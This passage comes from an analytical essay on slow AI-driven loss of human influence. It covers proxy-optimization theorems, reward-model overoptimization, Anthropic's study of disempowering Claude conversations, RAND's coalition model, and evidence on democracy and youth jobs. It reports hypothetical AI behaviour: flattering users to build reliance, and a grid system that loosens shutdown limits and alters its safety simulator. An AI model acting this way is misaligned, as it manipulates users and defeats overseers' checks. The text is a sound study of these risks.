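When a change began only five years ago, little generational forgetting has occurred, because nearly every adult remembers what came before. Forgetting can happen faster inside an organization. If 15% of a tax office's staff leave each year, about 44% of the original staff remain after five years, and the newcomers may never have seen a clerk overrule the software.

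The Twitter evidence suggests that forgetting within a life can begin within five years, since people can stop remarking on a repeated condition in about that time. But people still notice most of a decline while it is under way. In the benefits example, residents perceive 4.1 of the 5 points lost in the first five years, because they still compare the present mostly with the time before the decline.

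Over so short a period, random variation is a bigger obstacle to noticing a decline than forgetting is. In Diamond's climate, a summer has only about a 60% chance of being warmer than one five years earlier. A defender who thinks AI has already caused a decline that few people have noticed would do better to argue that the decline is still small compared with ordinary ups and downs than to argue that people have forgotten how things were.

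## What formal models of proxy optimization show

If people can't reliably notice a slow decline, defenders of the slow-failure stories need other reasons to expect one. They can use a mathematical model to prove that a loss follows from certain assumptions, and critics can then check whether those assumptions hold. Part I of Christiano's story suits this approach because its main claim is about what happens to the things a proxy leaves out.

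### Measured and unmeasured goods

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants more of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot, which stands for any AI system, a fixed goal that includes only some of the attributes.

They first prove that if the robot's work settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the robot could score higher by moving resources from it to an attribute in its goal.

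This doesn't yet show that anyone is worse off. Suppose a city divides 100 units of money between patrols that lower reported crime (x) and services that nobody measures (y). It starts with 20 units on patrols and 80 on services. An AI system then moves money to patrols because the mayor watches only the crime figures. The table shows residents' welfare under two assumptions about how much they need the services.

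| x | y | Welfare if √x + √y | Welfare if ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | no lower limit |

In both columns, welfare rises as the first 30 units are moved and falls as the rest are. With square roots, welfare ends at 10 because residents can live without y. With natural logarithms, welfare falls without limit, by about 2.3 each time y shrinks to a tenth of its size. The logarithm fits better if y includes clean water, because no number of patrols makes up for having no water.

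Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes welfare below any chosen level, however low. First, for every level of welfare, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that continuing to change the world in one direction eventually leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. Second, the minimum of an attribute the proxy omits must be low enough. The logarithm column meets the first condition if ln x and ln y are the attributes. The theorem doesn't cover the square-root column, because welfare there can't drop below zero.

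One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, good engagement, variety and the community's well-being, but include only the first two in the system's goal. Total value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two of the four they include.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth (2026) objects that the theorem shows only that optimization would be disastrous if the minimum were low enough. If a law required the city to spend at least 10 units on y, welfare would stop falling at 12.6 in one column and 6.8 in the other. Neth also thinks the compactness condition excludes too much, because a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

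He suggests looking at the best affordable state instead. If some unmeasured good is above its minimum there, as y is at 50, then optimizing x alone can't reach that state. Both columns meet this condition. But the condition shows only that people miss the best outcome, and they may still end up better off than they started. If a city began by spending 5 units on each service and left 90 idle, optimizing x alone would raise its square-root welfare from 4.5 to 10. This is close to Christiano's picture, in which people get richer but miss much of what they could have had.

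A proxy can also be harmless. If volunteers provided y at no cost to the city, more money for x would be a pure gain. If welfare were 2x + y, spending everything on x would be the best policy. The harm therefore depends on whether the unmeasured good is essential and whether it competes for resources. An auditor can investigate both for one city's budget, but nobody has a complete list of what matters to a whole society. The theorem also can't show whether the losses would take five years or five hundred.

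### Measuring everything, with the wrong weights

Adding y to the proxy may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. In the city, the proxy 3x + y rewards both kinds of spending, yet it is highest when all the money goes to x. A proxy with the same weights but the right diminishing returns does much less damage. If the system maximizes 3√x + √y, it spends 90 on x and 10 on y, which leaves welfare about 11% below the best possible.

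Cross and colleagues prove that at least one proxy of this kind leads to the worst of the efficient states, where a state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. In their example, an AI system running a restaurant has an objective that includes both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, but it sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

Other tests compare a system's values with people's across all possible states. In one example, a railway junction has four possible settings. The system agrees with people about three of them but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash, so optimization selects that setting.

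These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how often training would produce them. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. To estimate the danger, researchers would need to know which proxies real training tends to produce.

### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first limits side effects by making the system hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain on the proxy is also a real gain. If the city spent 20 units of money on x and 50 on y and had 30 unspent, the system could raise x to 50, which would increase welfare, measured as the sum of the square roots of x and y, from 11.5 to 14.1. But if the 30 units were already committed, the system could do nothing. Someone also has to identify the attributes the system must leave alone, which they acknowledge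 is difficult when those attributes are numerous and unknown.

The second remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals, the person switches the robot off or gives it a new goal made up of the attributes on which an extra unit of resources would do the most good. In the city example, that attribute is x at first and y once x has passed 50. The mayor can stop the system at the best point if it moves 10 units between reviews, but not if it moves all 80 before the first review, because the damage has already happened by then.

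This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them able to change its goal. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to retain that ability. Christiano expects the system to become too complicated for people to correct, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the power to correct it. The theorem doesn't settle this dispute, because it assumes that the proxy never changes. Researchers can check how often agencies revise their targets, and how long they take to revise a target after discovering that someone has manipulated it.

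The model also assumes that the robot optimizes without limit. Rohin Shah praised the formalization in his Alignment Newsletter, but in the comments he doubted that a maximizer is a good model of the AI systems developers would build by default.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes. Policing provides an example of each:

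- **Regressional:** The proxy is only partly correlated with the goal. The district with the lowest reported crime is probably safer than average, but part of its lead is luck.
- **Extremal:** The correlation breaks down outside the usual range. A fall from 100 reported crimes to 90 may mean safer streets, while a fall to zero probably means that nobody is keeping records.
- **Causal:** The proxy doesn't cause the goal. Quiet districts may file their paperwork on time because officers have little else to do, but ordering every district to file on time won't make any of them quieter.
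- **Adversarial:** People or AI systems manipulate the proxy, as when commanders record crimes as lesser offenses.

Regressional error alone doesn't make a proxy harmful. Suppose true safety and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any district's lead in the figures then reflects a real lead in safety, so districts with better figures are still safer on average. A story in which optimization makes things worse must involve one of the other three mechanisms or a different kind of error.

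### Over-optimized rewards

Researchers can observe a proxy failing when chatbots are trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second AI system, called a reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model, which is a proxy for people's judgment.

The standard early experiment is in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they treated one large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they optimized harder against a small model, the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

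When they generated n answers and kept the one that the small model rated highest, the gain in the true score followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's original behavior, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance, so a developer who knows where the peak is can stop there. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

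Reward models trained on more data led to better true scores. The more capable of two chatbots gained less from optimization but didn't over-optimize more, which is weak evidence against the idea that capability by itself makes a proxy fail sooner. The experiment shows that true scores can rise and then fall as optimization continues, but an AI system assigned those "true" scores.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the size of rare errors affects the result. In a light-tailed distribution, such as people's heights, extreme values are very rare. In a heavy-tailed one, such as wealth, a single value can exceed thousands of others combined.

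Suppose there are a million answers whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The reward model scores them all correctly except one, chosen at random, which gets 1,000 extra points. The highest scorer among ten random answers will have a quality of about 9. The highest scorer among all one million will be the one with the error, and its expected quality is only 5, the same as for an answer picked at random.

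Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than before training. Developers often penalize a chatbot for moving far from its original behavior, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because the chatbot needs to give hugely overrated answers only occasionally. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimization can keep producing real gains.

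"Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that people end up worse off. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, optimizing the measure harms the goal. The paper proves that the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which form applies. A slow-failure story in which people lose what they already have requires the strong form.

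Kwa and colleagues also tested for heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of texts with two public reward models and searching for texts with unusually high scores. The results were consistent with light tails, though they couldn't search every possible text.

Light tails aren't enough for safety if the errors depend on quality. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers correctly but makes large errors about average ones. The highest scores will then go to average answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the decline Gao and colleagues observed. Developers can look for it by asking people to judge high-scoring answers carefully. This check is much harder for tasks like helping Bob decide about Alice, where people don't learn the true quality in time.

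Later work, including *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), has tried to do without the assumption of independence. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers need a principled limit on how strongly general-purpose AI optimizes. Its conclusion about loss of control depends on Goodhart's law and on a separate assumption, instrumental convergence, which is the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek power and resources.

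Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a fixed, outcome-based goal safe for a very capable system. They acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting flaws in their goals have been harmless. In their hypothetical example, a system maintains the software for an electricity grid and has to reduce outages while passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator, which makes a catastrophic blackout much more likely.

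In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer has to describe a safe outcome and enough alternatives in case that outcome proves unreachable. If each described outcome had one chance in a million of being reachable, the designer would need about a million of them. This assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The researchers relax this assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the designer's task could remain enormous. Experimenters can test the original assumption by checking how accurately a reward model trained on some situations scores unfamiliar ones.

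Their theorem also assumes a fixed goal, and they suggest letting AI keep learning people's preferences after deployment. In the same model, an AI with suitably limited capability produces better results than no AI, so the danger comes from optimizing too hard. Competition matters to the slow-failure stories partly because it could push companies to optimize past the point where it helps.

### An adviser that people come to rely on

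In the models so far, people's ability to judge for themselves does not change. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers an AI system that can only give advice. In his example, someone asks for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and after a year can't find the route alone.

Oberman writes ε for the fraction of the time the person follows the advice:

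ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

The system can send messages that build the user's reliance on it, for example by flattering them. Each such message closes a share η of the remaining gap to complete reliance, and a share δ of reliance fades each round. The system's reward is the user's approval. A message that builds reliance gets a little less approval now, but users who rely on the system more rate its later answers higher.

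In Oberman's numerical example, sending such a message lowers approval by 0.1 units. The first one raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and each round counts 5% less than the one before. Over 15 rounds, the message adds about 0.097 units, so it isn't worth sending. Over 16 rounds, it adds about 0.102, and the best strategy is to build reliance. If the relationship has no end, the system keeps doing this for 64 rounds, until the user follows it about 47% of the time.

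Developers can't prevent this by checking a system's influence only at the start, because its messages change that influence. Wiping its memory often enough removes the incentive to make the user rely on it. A fixed cap on influence limits how much control the user could lose from then on. Neither measure reverses the effects of advice the user has already followed.

Oberman measures control by what the person could still secure if the adviser turned hostile. He counts any benefit from a helpful adviser separately, as a credit. The model therefore shows that the person becomes more exposed to harm, but whether harm follows depends on what the adviser recommends.

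The model produces the bad result only if reliance grows with use and people approve of the same answer more when they rely on the system more. Experimenters could test the second assumption by comparing how much new and long-standing users approve of identical answers. The model leaves out people who use the reasons behind the advice to form their own plans. It covers one user at a time, and Oberman points out that the people who would enforce a cap across a whole society may rely on the same AI.

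### A whole society

None of the models above can test Kulveit and colleagues' fifth claim, that losses in the economy, the state and culture make one another worse, because none includes all three. Ely and Szentes's economy of self-copying machines, for example, has no government. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) covers a whole population, but it proposes a goal for AI systems and doesn't simulate a society. Its formula combines individuals' ability to achieve many possible goals and gives more weight to people with little power.

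A simple calculation shows what a society-wide simulation would have to establish. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence in each of the three areas, and AI directly removes 10 points from each. Each point lost in one area then removes k points from each of the other two. If L is the final loss in each area, then L = 10 + 2kL, so L = 10/(1 − 2k).

| k | Final loss in each area |
|---|---|
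| −0.25 | 6.7 points |
| 0 | 10 points |
| 0.25 | 20 points |
| 0.40 | 50 points |
| 0.45 | 100 points |

The same direct harm can be minor or total, depending on k. Kulveit and colleagues expect k to be positive, since people with less money have less political influence. Jedlička's point about backlash implies that k could be negative, because people who lose jobs may defend their political rights more fiercely. A simulation that assumed k = 0.45 would produce disempowerment but give no reason to expect it. Researchers would have to estimate k from records of how lost income has affected people's political influence, and k might change once the economy no longer needs people's work.

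## Attempts to measure the loss of human influence

Researchers can't estimate how lost income affects people's political power until they can measure both, and power is much harder to measure. Most existing figures measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that these figures don't distinguish people who gain power by using AI from people who lose it. Programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost control of their work, or they may be directing bigger projects than they could have managed alone, and the adoption figure is the same either way.

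The post recommends supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. It also suggests some signs of disempowerment: people may become less able to predict what a system will do, report that they have lost power, or "rubber-stamp" AI decisions.

Prediction matters because people can have options without being able to use them. Someone holding a remote control for the whole universe has little power if nobody has told her what the buttons do. Similarly, an artist who can picture a painting and then produce it has a kind of power that someone choosing among AI-generated images lacks.

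Attempts to measure the loss of human influence can easily end up measuring AI's role instead. The website *Tracking AI Influence*, whose makers worry about gradual disempowerment, collects figures on AI's influence over economic, cultural and social functions. But the normal technology thesis also predicts that AI's role will grow, so growth alone doesn't tell us which view is right.

### Conversations with Claude

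In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write the gradual disempowerment paper.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, if a resident is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an AI system could convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic growth above the nature she cares about, or draft a public comment that misstates her view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is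 no less empowered.

Transcripts rarely show what users truly value, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor, for example, has the potential to disempower a patient because she controls his prescriptions and shapes what he believes about his health, even if she never misuses her position.

The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe." Anthropic published these approximate rates:

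| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

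The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with roughly 5% for health and for society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. Users typically asked for this kind of help, such as whether a partner was manipulative or what message to send, and they rarely pushed back on the answer.

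Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. The researchers could detect these cases only if the user mentioned them in the same conversation, so the true rates are probably higher.

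The rates of severe cases are less certain than they look. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe." Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to small errors. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severely distorting beliefs, these mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate of 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating the rates as precise.

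### A rise without a known cause

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift toward riskier topics can't fully explain the increase, because the share also rose within those topics.

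The increase began around the time Anthropic released two new models, but it continued gradually for months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also have produced the increase by making fewer basic mistakes. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month. Fifty have disempowerment potential, and 400 others are complaints about simple errors. If the complaints fall to 100 and nothing else changes, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to about 7%.

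Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's value judgments or scripts, and often to have regretted it. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

Training on such ratings could teach a chatbot to disempower people. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and selected the one that one of Anthropic's reward models scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the reward model didn't push Claude toward or away from them.

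### What conversations can't show about a society

Sharma and colleagues' definition limits what their data can show about slow failure. They point out that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. A population could therefore lose its jobs and political influence and still count as empowered, provided everyone understood what had happened. Conversely, millions of people could follow bad dating advice from AI without any effect on who controls the tax office.

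The researchers suggest how the two kinds of disempowerment could connect. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI. If these teams work faster but their output no longer reflects what their human members value, the economy could drift from human values even while people still hold the jobs. Conversation data can't test this, because a test would have to compare what the teams produce with what people produce alone. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow a user who became more dependent over several months.

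Only companies that run popular chatbots have enough conversations to repeat the work, though Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts so that others can try. No equivalent record shows how often friends, doctors and horoscopes distorted people's judgment before chatbots existed. A company could also improve its score without helping anyone, for example by training its chatbot to end every answer by asking what the user values. The model doing the rating might then give better scores even though users kept copying the scripts.

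### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the research organization RAND, try to measure collective influence directly in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes as the study of how to combine voters' possibly conflicting preferences into a compromise.

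In the model, an institution is a group choosing among options. A coalition is decisive for a choice if its members can settle it whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end this power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

Suppose five people decide benefit appeals by majority vote. Any three of them can settle a case, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. The government then gives some of the seats to AI systems.

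| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first replacement changes only a fifth of the seats but removes six of the ten ways people can win without AI support. After the second, the three remaining people can still overrule the AI systems, but only if they all agree. After the third, people can no longer overrule them.

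Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement and describe two other ways people can lose influence. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If two members of the original board retire and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can settle a case. The minimal coalitions are still entirely human, but they have shrunk from three people to two.

In AI agenda control, AI influences which options reach the people who vote. Suppose all five board members are human, but an AI system prepares the list of possible remedies and the board can't add to it. A remedy now needs three votes and a place on the list, so every coalition that can secure it includes the AI. The number of all-human coalitions that can secure a remedy falls from ten to zero, although an observer would still see five people voting. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview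 with Boudreaux, describes this as the subtlest of the three, because people don't know about the options that AI has left out.

The count can also mislead if an AI influences how the members vote. Suppose two of the five people always vote as an AI system recommends. The count would still be ten all-human coalitions, but the AI would in effect control two votes and lose only when the other three all voted against it. If those three voted independently and at random, this would happen one time in eight, so the AI would get its way 87.5% of the time. By comparison, if all five members voted independently and at random, each would be on the winning side about 69% of the time.

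### An end state and how to avoid it

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and Moon and Boudreaux propose monitoring how far an institution is from that state. Counting coalitions isn't enough to recognize a loss of human control, because a five-person board that requires unanimity for every decision also has only one minimal coalition, the whole board. The danger depends on who belongs to the coalition, so composition has to be measured as well as number and size.

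The mathematics also doesn't show that people could never recover from the end state. In the interview, Boudreaux gives practical reasons why they might not, such as lost skills. These reasons resemble Clarke's mechanisms for lock-in. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organizations also assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A tax office could do this by processing a sample of returns without AI every year and recording how long it takes.

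Anyone who knows an institution's formal rules can count its decisive coalitions, and a count under the rules from before AI provides a baseline. Finding out who decides in practice requires voting records or experiments. The approach suits boards and parliaments better than markets, where it is hard to say which group of people determines a wage or a price.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of humans in decisive coalitions for matters such as military force and critical infrastructure. An agency could game this requirement by appointing people who sign whatever the AI recommends.

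There is no agreed measure yet. Two months after the RAND model appeared, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even within military AI.

### Overrides and planted errors

RAND also suggests tracking simpler trends, including how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. Agencies could collect this data from their own software. But the override rate may fall either because the AI is making fewer mistakes or because people have stopped looking for them.

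Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong, and an official corrects 80 of the errors. Three years later, she corrects only 16. The drop could mean that the AI now makes only 20 errors and she still corrects 80% of them, or that it still makes 100 and she now corrects only 16%.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* describes a test for whether an official still checks claims carefully or just rubber-stamps them. An auditor adds 50 claims with known errors to the official's workload. The official should catch about 40 if she is as careful as before, and about 8 if she has become careless. An inspector general could run such a test, but would need to start early to have a baseline. The official's agency shouldn't choose the errors, since it could plant obvious ones.

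A commenter on the post thought this test would probably catch many failures of oversight, but mainly expected ones that are easy to test for. An official may spot an error and do nothing because she fears legal liability, or her office may take months to act on her report. To catch these failures, an auditor would have to follow each planted error until the agency corrected the decision.

### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

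Kulveit and colleagues proposed indicators for each of the three systems in their argument. For the economy, these include AI's share of national income, counted separately from wages and income from capital, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. For culture, they include how much popular content AI mostly creates. For the state, they include the complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Each has practical problems:

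| Indicator | Who could collect it | Baseline | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of national income | Statistical agencies | Decades of data on wages and capital, but no separate category for AI | Companies report AI as ordinary software |
| Major corporate decisions made by AI | Auditors or financial regulators | None | A manager signs what AI has decided |
| Popular content mostly made by AI | Online platforms, or researchers who sample them | Archives from before chatbots | Creators hide their use of AI |
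| Complexity of laws | Anyone with access to the statutes | Many decades | Legislators move the details into regulations |
| Influence of democratic mechanisms | Political scientists comparing polls with policy | Decades of polls in some countries | AI persuades voters to want what the government already plans |

Only the last indicator is directly about people's influence. The others mostly track AI's role, so they raise the same difficulty as the programmers' code. For example, if ordinary people owned the AI systems, a high AI share of national income wouldn't show that they had lost economic power. That share would be more informative if combined with figures on who receives the money and how easily someone else could take it away.

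The last indicator, agreement between polls and policy, is the hardest to measure. A government may ignore a poll because it doesn't care what voters want or because a court has ruled their preferred policy unconstitutional, so researchers would have to decide in advance which disagreements count. Even a reliably measured decline in agreement wouldn't prove that AI had caused it.

### One score or many

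Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale for human agency that runs from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence). They acknowledge that the scale doesn't show how influence is distributed among people. A score of 0.5 could describe a country where everyone has some say, or one where half the people have all of it. They also distinguish people's present influence from the chance of losing it permanently. A country could score well on present influence while closing the schools it would need to train people to replace AI.

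Researchers proposed the AI Power Disparity Index in 2025. It would describe the power that groups hold over one another rather than combine it into a single total. The proposal starts with four groups: governments, technology companies, academia and civil society, which includes the general public. For each group's power over another, the index would record what resources the first group has, how it can use them, which of the other's actions it can affect, how strongly it can affect them, and what each side loses as a result. Four groups have 12 such relationships, since each has some power over the other three. With six features for each, the index would need at least 72 entries.

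Nobody has yet collected the indicators, so the index has no baseline. Its designers want experts from all four groups to choose the indicators through several rounds of anonymous questionnaires, with a summary of the answers after each round. Anonymity should make it harder for prominent company researchers to dominate. The groups would still have an interest in choosing indicators that suited them, and some indicators would be easy to inflate. For example, one possible indicator of influence over the political agenda is the number of press releases a group issues, which the designers admit is imperfect.

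The index would be most useful for detecting power concentration, for example if technology companies gained power over governments while the public lost it. It is less suited to the end state Kulveit and colleagues describe, because all four groups consist of people. If AI systems gained power over every group equally, the groups' power over one another might not change. Researchers could add AI systems as a fifth group, which would raise the number of relationships from 12 to 20. They would then have to decide when an AI system holds power itself and when it extends the power of the company that runs it.

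## Telling AI's effects apart from other causes of decline

Even if researchers agreed on a measure of people's influence and it fell, they would still have to find out whether AI was the cause. Several declines that people connect with AI began long before AI could do much. In 1964 about three-quarters of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, and by 1980 only about a quarter did. American workers' share of national income fell in the 2000s and again after the COVID-19 pandemic. Liberty Street Economics, a research blog of the New York Fed, found that the recent fall followed the business cycle much as earlier falls had.

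### Two decades of democratic decline

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to rate how democratic countries are. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, combine the ratings into a score from 0 to 1, which covers free elections, civil liberties, and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the executive. The date when the world average peaked depends on how much weight each country gets:

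| Weight of each country | Peak | Fall from the peak to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% |
| Population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% |
| Economic output | 0.60 in 2000 | over 36% |

The number of countries becoming less democratic rose from 12 in 2005 to a record 50 in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, and was 44 in 2025. So AI chatbots can't have started the decline.

So many figures are available that people can find support for almost any suspected cause. Measured by population, democracy peaked in 2003, the year before Facebook's founding, but someone who blames the algorithms that select social-media posts could cite the 2012 peak instead. Someone else could credit AI with helping democracy because fewer countries have been in decline since ChatGPT appeared. Nord and colleagues warn against reading much into that drop. Later data may revise the number upward, and in Russia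 and Türkiye the decline ended because an autocracy was firmly in place.

To identify AI's effect, researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Suppose a country's democracy score falls by one point a year for 20 years before AI arrives and keeps falling at the same rate for ten years afterward. The same trend could appear if AI had no effect, if AI replaced older causes as they faded, or if AI prevented an even steeper fall.

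Many governments became less democratic while they still needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. This raises a problem for the gradual disempowerment argument, because needing people wasn't enough to keep those governments accountable.

### Young workers and AI

Researchers have much better data on jobs than on democracy. Jobs matter to the slow-failure stories because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence as institutions stop needing their work. The most active dispute is about workers in their early twenties.

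*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, roughly the share of tasks that a language model could do or speed up, and divides them into five groups.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would now employ 110 young people for every 100 in 2022 instead of 89, a shortfall of 19%. Older workers show no similar gap between more and less exposed occupations.

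In August 2025, the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a 13% decline after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. The researchers have since switched to the simpler comparison, by which the gap has grown four percentage points, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Measuring that growth from the original 13% would wrongly give six points, because that figure was calculated differently.

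Two details fit an explanation based on AI. If AI took over beginners' tasks, one would expect firms to hire fewer young people, and the gap does come from reduced hiring rather than from more young people leaving. The decline in young workers' employment is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, with no comparable decline where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

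### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame interest rates for the decline in jobs most exposed to AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They note that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US central bank began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Almost half of the total decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Few companies could have reorganized their work around a new and unreliable chatbot by then.

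They also explain how a general hiring freeze could appear to affect only young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year, the 22-year-olds turn 23 and nobody replaces them. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while older groups keep their size because younger colleagues age into them. The lack of a gap among older workers is therefore weaker evidence that AI is the cause than it first appears.

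Frank and colleagues found in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) that unemployment risk in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release.

In their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves their estimate almost unchanged. But they concede part of the point about timing. Once they adjust for changes affecting whole firms, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. AI is also a more plausible cause of a decline that started in 2024 than of an earlier one, but they found in their August revision that these firm-level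 estimates depend heavily on how they process the data.

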